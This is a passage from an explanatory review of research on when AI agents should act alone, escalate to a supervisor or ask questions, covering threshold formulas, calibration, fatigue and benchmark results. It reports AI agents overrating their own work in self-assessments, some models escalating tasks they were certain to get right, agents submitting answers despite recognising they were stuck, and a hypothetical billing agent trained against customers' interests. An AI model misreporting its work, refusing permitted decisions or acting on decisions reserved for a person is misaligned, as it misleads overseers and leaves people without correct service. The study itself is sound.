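Two opposing effects move the threshold during the task. Early on, the large amount of remaining work is a reason to hand off, which raises the threshold, but the prospect of better evidence is a reason to wait, which lowers it. Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that the thresholds always rise over time, but withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample.

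A simulation of 40-step tasks set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handoff and 0.002 for each step. The step penalty was so small that waiting for more evidence was usually the better choice. The best threshold for handing off was 0.02 near the start and 0.08 near the end, then jumped to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. When Shaikh multiplied the step penalty by ten, the threshold began at almost 1, which means handing off immediately, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and then rose again.

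The formula that ignores waiting did badly in the first of these simulations. Its threshold at the first step was 0.828, but the junior's overall success rate was only 0.60, so it handed off 62% of tasks when the junior had barely started. It reached 93.4% accuracy at a cost of 0.129 per task (for computing and handoffs), while the best policy reached 96.0% at 0.111.

### Why calibration matters more than a better rule

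Shaikh also simulated a constant threshold, tuned to the same cost as the best policy. It reached 95.8% accuracy, so the best policy's extra calculation gained only 0.2 percentage points. Misleading evidence made a much larger difference. When Shaikh made the junior's uncertainty signals look like those of a success on 30% of the tasks it was going to fail, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed off also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the junior looked confident on tasks where it needed help.

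A mathematical result helps explain this. If the agent uses the threshold at which finishing alone and handing off cost the same, the avoidable loss is at most L times the average gap between the agent's estimate of p and the best estimate its evidence allows. With L = 50 and an average gap of 0.10, that limit is $5 per decision, the same as the overconfident support agent's worst case. An upper limit doesn't prove by itself that a better rule would gain less than better calibration. The case for putting calibration first rests on the simulation, where Shaikh chose how much misleading evidence to add.

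An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still report confidence that is useless for deciding which tasks to hand off. For example, it might report 0.70 on every task and be right on 70% of them. Shaikh therefore recommends judging agents by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An agent scores worse if it fails to tell easy tasks from hard ones, as well as if it is overconfident.

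### A test with two coding models

Shaikh tested part of the theory on two sizes of Alibaba's open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the junior and the 7-billion version as the senior. Both attempted 257 short programming problems, and automatic tests checked their solutions. The junior solved 62.3% and the senior 80.9%. As the junior wrote each solution, a simple statistical model used the junior's uncertainty about each token so far to estimate the chance that the solution would work.

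As soon as this estimate fell below a fixed threshold, the first policy stopped the junior and gave the problem to the senior. The second let the junior finish and then escalated its least promising solutions. Both policies solved about 75% of the problems, the first with 14,841 tokens and the second with 21,273. The first policy escalated 37% of the problems, on average less than a third of the way through the junior's solution, and generated about as many tokens as the junior would have on its own. But it used more computation than the junior would have alone, because the senior is nearly five times as large and each of its tokens takes more computation.

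Shaikh published three predictions before the test. The first was that escalating partway through would beat other ways of choosing between the models at the same cost. It did beat waiting for a finished solution, but Shaikh did not run the other planned comparison, with a router that chooses a model before work begins. The second prediction, that the estimates would get better at separating successes from failures as the junior wrote, also held. They were no better than chance at the start, but by the end a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time. Stopping the junior early therefore saves tokens but means relying on less accurate estimates.

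The third prediction was that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse. Shaikh did not test it, so only theory and simulation support the paper's main practical claim so far. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether a moving one would help real models.

The results also show the problem with using a single q. The senior solved 80.9% of all the problems but only 54 of the 97 that the junior failed, or 56%. It must have solved about 96% of those the junior solved. An operator who puts the overall figure into the formula will expect too much from escalating the hardest problems. Even perfect escalation would have reached only 83.3%, because neither model solved the remaining 43 problems.

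### A receiver with other aims

A receiver can give the wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or because it has different aims from the sender. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026, conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) analyzes both possibilities together. When a person (the "principal") considers letting an AI agent make decisions for her, she has to weigh its accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (the options and problems open to it).

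They find a sharp difference between trusting an agent with any decision, which they call universal delegation, and trusting it with only a particular kind of decision. If the agent shares the principal's aims, universal delegation requires "total trust". This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must then expect at least that amount herself.

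If its aims may differ from hers, she must also end up agreeing with its preferences once she knows what it believes and wants. If they still ranked some pair of options differently, she could face a choice between those two, and she would then do better to choose for herself. Universal delegation therefore requires almost perfect alignment.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent will forecast either 60% or 40%. She is sure that the agent is too cautious, and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. She will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. If the price is 50 cents, the agent buys only when it will rain and gains her 25 cents on average, while she would break even alone. If the price is 90 cents, the agent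 never buys, but she wouldn't buy without its forecast either. So she can't lose by delegating, although at 90 cents she would disagree with the agent's refusal whenever it forecast 60%.

Access to better options can make up for some misalignment. In another example, Alice can accept or refuse any of three gambles, while Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. Both accept a gamble only if its average payoff is zero or more. A gamble picked at random then yields 0.67 on average if Alice decides and 1.90 if Bob does, only because some of his gambles are better. Bob's interests would conflict with Alice's if he charged her a fee of 1 each time, but she would still gain by delegating to him.

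The shop's billing agent could be a receiver of this sort if its builder has trained it to keep refunds low. The support agent can still ask it whether the ledger shows a returned payment, provided the billing agent reports the ledger truthfully. But letting it decide whether a customer deserves an exception would be unwise. In the earlier formula, the difference in aims lowers q for the question about the exception and hardly affects it for the question about the ledger.

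Herrmann and colleagues assume that everyone involved has consistent preferences and maximizes expected value, and they acknowledge that neural networks may not. To use their method, a principal would also need to know how likely the agent is to want different things, which is much harder to find out than how often its answers are right or wrong.

### A receiver who gets tired

A human receiver's q can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% late in the morning. If the supervisor's q fell by a similar amount, from 0.95 to 0.84, the agent's threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.74. An agent that is 80% sure should then ask her early in the morning but decide alone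 late in the morning.

Mou and colleagues keep the same rule but use the current value of q, which their system estimates from the expert's recent record. The system has her results only for cases it has sent her, so if it stops sending them, it cannot detect that she has recovered.

The calculation gets harder if handoffs tire the receiver. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of the number of cases already received that day. Accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then declines. Once accuracy is declining, each handoff makes later ones less valuable, so the system has to plan the whole day's cases together. The experiments use simulated people, and the model doesn't let accuracy recover after a break.

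This effect can matter even when it is small. Suppose each extra request lowers the supervisor's q by 0.001 for the next 100 requests she handles. With L = 50, this costs the shop $5 in later mistakes, as much as the time she spends on the request itself. A handoff then costs $10 in total, and the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75. An agent that considers one case at a time will miss the extra $5, because the mistakes occur in other customers' cases.

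### Decisions reserved for a person

These formulas have no term for who completes the task, so they rate two parties equally if both would be equally accurate at the same cost. This is often reasonable, since the customer mostly wants the right refund, and it means an agent should get no credit for finishing the work itself. A test that counts only the tasks an agent completes alone would penalize every handoff, including those that save the shop money. But the formulas give the wrong answer when a decision belongs to a particular person, as with the $240 refund that exceeds the agent's cap.

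Assigning a very large loss to an error on such a decision does not guarantee a handoff. With L = 10,000 and c = 5, the threshold under the basic rule rises to 0.9995. An agent that is 99.99% sure still acts, because acting has an expected loss of 1 and handing off has a loss of 5. A larger L moves the threshold closer to 1, but an agent that is sure enough, or overconfident enough, will always pass it.

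This remedy stops working much sooner when the supervisor is fallible. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold q − c/L approaches q but never exceeds it.

| Cost of an error (L), with c = 5 | Threshold if the supervisor is always right | Threshold if she is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9495 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999995 | 0.949995 |

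An agent that is 96% sure would therefore keep a decision rather than hand it to a supervisor who is right 95% of the time, even if an error cost a million dollars. This makes sense for minimizing errors, since the agent is slightly more likely to be right. A high error cost is a reason to give the decision to whoever is most accurate, who may not be the supervisor.

A better version applies a penalty, K, whenever the agent acts without permission, even if its decision turns out to be right. Carrying on now costs K + (1 − p)L, and even an agent that is completely certain should hand off if K is greater than c + (1 − q)L. In the $50 example a penalty of $8 would be enough, because a handoff costs $7.50. But if the supervisor were away and reaching her would cost $20, a confident agent would accept the penalty and act. The operator could set K higher, but would have to foresee every circumstance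 in which a handoff might become expensive. A penalty also implies that there is some price at which the agent may make the decision, which may be what the shop wants for a minor rule but isn't what a cap on refunds normally means.

The alternative is a constraint, which removes the forbidden action before the agent compares its options. Scerri and colleagues added constraints to their assistants because users wanted to keep some decisions for themselves, regardless of the calculation. For example, a user could forbid the assistant from acting without asking if the user was in the office at meeting time. The planning software then had to find the best plan with zero probability of the forbidden action. It also ruled out earlier steps that might leave the assistant with no permitted action. In the shop, this would stop the support agent from promising the customer her $240 before the supervisor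 decides.

A constraint holds however confident the agent is, but applying it still requires determining which cases it covers. Payment software can easily check a $100 cap. A rule that reserves "unusual exceptions" for the supervisor is harder to apply, because the agent has to judge what is unusual and may be confidently wrong about that too.

The shop also bears a cost when nobody replies, but the agent can't use a plan like H(5)A for a reserved decision. It can send a reminder, try another person with the same authority, or tell the customer that the answer will take until tomorrow. If the supervisor is tired, that may be a good reason to hold the request until the morning, but it doesn't justify deciding without her. The cost comparison can still help the agent choose among these steps, all of which leave the decision with someone entitled to make it.

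## Experiments on whether models escalate when they are likely to be wrong

An agent that follows the basic rule needs a good estimate of its chance of being right and a threshold that suits the consequences of errors and escalations. If it escalates too rarely, it may be overestimating its accuracy, or it may know its accuracy and accept too much risk. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models in a way that separates these two causes.

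Each test is a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model reads a case, explains its reasoning in one sentence and makes a yes-or-no prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The cases come from large sets of recorded human decisions, so each prediction can be checked against the actual decision. The model predicts whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher.

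Most prompts also contain a sentence that the researchers call the signal. It shows how well a simple rule predicts cases of this kind, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model that follows the rule can expect to be right 91% of the time, so it doesn't have to guess its own accuracy. The researchers could then see how the model's escalation rate changed with the percentage.

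### Where each model draws the line

All eight models escalated less as the percentage in the signal rose, but their overall escalation rates differed greatly. To summarize each model with one number, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold because the prompts in this part of the study did not mention costs.

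| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. These thresholds are rough because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, which a straight line can't show.

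In the shop, where a wrong $50 refund costs ten times as much as asking the supervisor, a model should escalate any refund it is less than 90% likely to get right. GPT-5-nano's threshold would be close to that without any instructions. GPT-5-mini would decide most of the refunds that it had only a 60% chance of getting right, and Llama 3.3 70B would send the supervisor most of the refunds it was certain to get right. None of these thresholds is a mistake, since nobody had told the models what an error costs. But a shop that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. It couldn't have predicted this from the models' sizes, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

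### How accurate each model takes itself to be

The researchers then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalates 60% of loan cases without a signal, and also escalates 60% when the stated accuracy is 70%, it is behaving as if it expected to be right 70% of the time. The researchers can compare that figure with how often the model is right.

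Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 comparisons (66%), each of which covered one model and one kind of case. On average, the models were right 75% to 80% of the time, but their inferred estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-5-mini's estimates were too low for some kinds of case and too high for others, so a single threshold can't correct them. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments, although its average estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%).

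A model's confidence is also a poor guide to its threshold for escalating, so an operator has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident of the eight models but still escalated very readily. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most comparisons but acted on most of its predictions without escalating.

A model may escalate for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so its behavior is an imperfect measure of its confidence. A side experiment suggests that this happens. Six of the models faced dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and they escalated between 68% and 100% of them, with or without a signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as a sensible recognition of uncertainty, but it could equally be a learned habit of leaving moral decisions to people, regardless of how likely the model is to predict their answer. If a milder version of that habit affects decisions about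 loans or toxic comments, some of what was measured as underconfidence is reluctance to decide.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

In the next experiment, some prompts stated that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers also let two models reason for longer before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold, given the accuracy in the signal.

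| What the model had besides the signal | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B barely improved when it had only the costs or only the extra reasoning. With extra reasoning alone, it predicted better but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. It needed both because it had to reason to use the costs in a calculation. GPT-5-mini always does a little reasoning, which may be why stating the costs was enough to help it. The first row is a slightly unfair baseline, since a model that doesn't know the costs can match the right threshold only by luck. The last row is more informative, because GPT-5-mini was given the accuracy, the costs and time to reason, and still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

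The scoring gives every escalation the same penalty and treats it as always leading to the right answer. That is reasonable for loans, where the human is the lender. It's odd for hotel bookings, since a hotel manager can't know whether a guest will cancel any more than the model can. The model also has only two options, while a real agent could look something up first or ask a short question.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether models act on their own confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult exam questions that they could answer or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, as stated in the prompt. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost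 every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made no real difference. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, and only 19% of its decisions were the right choice given its stated confidence.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for code that failed, and the models estimated their chance of success before accepting or declining it. All the models were overconfident, but almost all their decisions were consistent with accepting a contract when their stated confidence was above a cut-off, provided the cut-off could vary with the money they had made so far.

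The two results are compatible if models use a cut-off that doesn't change with the stakes. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at $1, so a model with a fixed cut-off would have looked rational. The models in their experiment also gave the estimate and the decision in a single line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. This explanation fits Qwen3.5-9B, which hardly responded to stated costs until it could reason about them. It fits GPT-5-mini less well, because that model responded to costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment but hardly at all in Wang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that the first experiment supplied the accuracy, while in the second the model had to estimate it.

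Experience can also make a model more cautious without improving its judgment. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those it was offered, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose. But it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

If a model doesn't apply the rule, ordinary code can, using the model's stated confidence and the known penalty. Wang and colleagues calculated what this would have achieved on the hardest questions. All ten models would have scored better, and GPT-5-nano's loss would have almost disappeared, but all ten would still have scored less than zero, the score for declining every question. The code would have made the correct decisions given the models' stated confidence, but that confidence was too high.

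### Training the arithmetic and training the estimate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the rule. Each example shows how to work out the error rate from the signal's accuracy, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. If the signal gives 91% and a mistake costs four times as much as escalating, the result is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should implement. If a mistake costs twenty times as much, the result is 1.8, so the model should escalate.

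After this training, the model made the right choice in nearly every test, at cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did as well on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on, and almost as well when the researchers reworded the costs. So even a small model can learn a general procedure for calculating when to escalate.

The researchers then removed the signal. The model still followed its template and multiplied correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and even this overstates how well the model decides, because the made-up number affects the choice only at a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%. At a ratio of 2 the threshold is 50%, so any number in the made-up range leads the model to implement. At a ratio of 8 or more the threshold is at least 87.5%, so any number in the range leads it to escalate. At a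 ratio of 4, the model was right 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An agent in use is nearly always in this second situation. The shop can tell its support agent that a wrong refund costs ten times as much as asking, but nobody can tell it that it has an 83% chance of being right about a particular customer. Training of this kind teaches a model how to act on a probability, but doesn't teach it how to estimate one.

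Training that rewards accurate confidence estimates may help agents recognize when they are likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this on a small agent based on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which did household tasks in a text-based game. At every step the agent stated how confident it was that it would eventually succeed, and the training rewarded it for a good Brier score. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to less than 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

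The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and this was apparent from its first step. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Knowing which tasks it tends to fail would help an agent decide whether to take on a task, but would help less in deciding whether to hand it over halfway through. The training also needs many attempts with known outcomes, which are easier to get in a game than in a shop.

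### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in *Act or Escalate?* are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and predicting a loan decision is very different from hours of work with tools. In more recent studies, stronger agents predicted how well they would do on longer tasks, and most were still overconfident.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on sample cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones. After each run, the model read its own log and forecast its hidden score on a scale from 0 to 100. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 13 to 40. The models also gave ranges that they expected to contain the score 80%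 of the time, but the ranges contained it in only 55% of runs.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading model already did well, so even a model that could judge its performance on ordinary engineering fairly well would have guessed too high. They also found that the agents were overconfident because they relied on tests that resembled the sample cases and expected to do nearly as well on the hidden cases. In about half of the runs, the agent noted that its work might not carry over to new cases, but its forecast was just as inflated as in the other runs. On two tasks that required a solution to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, forecasts averaged between 75 and 82, while actual scores averaged between 24 and 33. An agent's forecasts on such tasks would need to be lowered by about 50 points,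 far more than its average error suggests.

Smaller models seem to be worse at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before they started. Qwen3.5-9B, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfident in nearly every comparison, overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and 41 on another. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, overestimated its own by 13 and 15 points. On one task both models gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This is a problem for systems in which a cheap model decides when to call an expensive one, because the decision depends on the cheap model's estimate.

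New models can misjudge their own work in opposite directions. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rate programs they had just written. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its work too highly, sometimes scoring a program in the mid-90s when it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work more than 10 points too low. But both models greatly overrated their attempts to rebuild the programming language PHP, guessing about 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

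Working on a task may not improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every tool call, the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that in long research tasks, measures of an agent's uncertainty early on do not predict whether it will fail. An agent that waits for more evidence before escalating, as Shaikh's calculation often recommends, may only become more confident in a wrong answer.

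Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine. Estimating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score. But it settled three of the eight conjectures that it rated between 80% and 89%, and only two of the 42 rated between 50% and 59%. An operator could use a record like this to set the escalation threshold, as in the content moderation study.

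None of these studies of newer agents let them hand work to anyone, so the results show how the agents judge their own chances of success but not how likely they must think they are to be wrong before they escalate. An operator can measure that threshold by running the two-turn test on past cases with known answers, and would have to repeat the test after every change of model.

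## Experiments on whether agents notice missing information and ask

An agent's confidence is no use as a warning if the agent has overlooked something. A support agent that misses the customer's remark about her bank may be almost certain that she is owed $240. Several research groups have therefore tested whether agents notice information gaps and then ask someone who can resolve them. An information gap is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement that the agent can't settle by itself.

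### Gaps that appear during the work

Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, released a test called HiL-Bench in April 2026. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could already do and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. In half of the tasks, the agent changes a large codebase, and in the other half, it writes a database query to answer a question.

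About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. For example, one question is about the number of "quick" pit stops but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

The agent can send questions to a tool called ask_human. The "human" is another language model with a list of the gaps and the information that fills them. If a question is about one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns only the words "irrelevant question". Very broad questions get no answer, and a question about two gaps gets an answer to only one of them.

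Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with about 61% when it could explore them. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

Elfeki and colleagues also checked that the tasks were hard because information was missing. They kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the missing information.

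### Scoring the questions

An agent could find many of the gaps by asking about everything, so Elfeki and colleagues score the questions as well as the finished work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent resolves four of a task's five gaps but asks fifty questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give it 44%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

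Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which won't suit every operator. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four gaps scores 33%, more than twice as much as the agent that asked fifty questions. But the agent that asked fifty resolved three more gaps with its 49 extra questions. If missing a gap is more than about 16 times as bad for the operator as answering a question, the agent with the lower score is the better choice.

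### The first results

When given all the information, the four models in the paper passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the software tasks. A pass means at least one correct solution in three attempts (Pass@3). When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues later revised the last two figures to 39.3% and 9.4%. The table uses the revised results but takes the number of questions from the first version of the paper.

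| Model and type of task | Tasks passed | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
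| GPT-5.4, software | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

An agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap, so pass rates understate how well agents ask questions. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. Agents can also rank differently on Ask-F1 and pass rate, as on the software tasks, where Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but passed the most tasks.

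Elfeki and colleagues think recall was lower on software because models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill in a missing requirement with whatever is usual. An undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as something only the company could explain.

### Three ways of failing

The GPT models asked one or two questions on tasks with almost four gaps. They seldom noticed a problem, but they were reasonably good at asking once they had, since about half of their questions were on target. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

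Gemini asked the most questions on the database tasks. Nearly two thirds of them failed to identify missing information, many because they were too broad, but it still found more than half of the gaps. It asked far fewer questions on the software tasks.

Claude explored for much longer than the others, using up to five times as many tokens. According to the paper, it often recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The figure usually given for this is 45%, or nine of the 20 failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up when it had nobody to ask. With ask_human available, the count was eight of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. The evidence that this failure is peculiar to Claude is therefore weak. The finding that GPT models asked too little is much better supported, because it is based on a count of questions across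 all the tasks.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that was rewarded. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

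Under these rewards, a question that uncovers a new gap in a task with four gaps adds 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore increases the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new gap. An operator whose staff are busy would probably want a higher threshold. Raising the penalty for a wasted question to 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

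The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. Its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks. Its pass rate rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on software tasks, though the software gain is only about two of the 30 tasks. Training on one type also helped with the other. Training only on database tasks raised Ask-F1 on software tasks from 4% to 12%, and training only on software tasks raised Ask-F1 on database tasks from 18% to 30%.

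Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. But it may simply have learned to ask several specific questions whatever the task. Every task in the training and the test had at least three gaps, so this habit would also have improved its results on both types. Tasks with nothing missing would help to distinguish these explanations. *CONTRA* (2026), which compares ways of choosing questions for programming problems, uses a benchmark with 80 such tasks, and any question an agent asks on them lowers its precision.

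### The same models in commercial products

For HiL-Bench, Scale AI ran every model in the same research software, but people mostly use these models in products whose own tools and instructions can make asking easier or harder. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, tested several of these products on HiL-Bench tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With the default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but they rarely used it. In some cases this was because the product discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

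The researchers then added ask_human as a second tool, with detailed instructions on when and how to ask. When they told Codex that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass rate rose to 53%. Similar wording added only about one question for Claude Code, which reached 12%. Removing an exception had more effect on Claude Code. Its instructions had let it skip a question if the codebase could settle the matter. A stricter version ruled out answers that the code merely implied, which improved its pass rate by about a fifth. Claude Code's best pass rate was 15%.

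An operator can therefore gain a great deal by changing the instructions, but has to test them on the particular product. The strict rule would also suit ordinary work less well. In HiL-Bench, the annotators made sure that the code never contains the missing information, so the rule's only drawback is a few irrelevant questions. In a real project, an agent following the rule would keep interrupting people with questions it could often have answered by reading the code.

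### Where models stood in December 2026

The newest models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.33. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 4.33.

These scores are Pass@3 for both types of task together. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 4.33, which fits its pass rates in the paper (5% on databases and 2% on software) but is far below its Ask-F1 (22% and 33%). Most of the scores also correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 13 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

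Even so, scores from the leaderboard shouldn't be compared with those from the paper. The paper's revised figures average 24% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leaderboard's explanatory text, which is older than its table, gives the same figures and still calls Opus 4.6 the best model. The table now lists 38.33 for Opus 4.6 and 35.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the two GPT models' scores have hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the change.

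Comparing models within the table avoids this problem, and there Claude Fable 5.2 passes twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Scores did not improve steadily from one release to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 39.67, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7. Neither drop is much larger than the margin of error.

The leaders now pass about as many tasks when they have to ask as the paper's models did with everything supplied (77% to 87% for the two types together). But Pass@3 counts a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, and an operator usually gets only one. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded on 41% of them would score 79%. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the leaders' success rate on a single attempt is probably between 41% and 80%. Pass@3 also doesn't penalize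 wasted questions, so a high score doesn't show that an agent asks sparingly.

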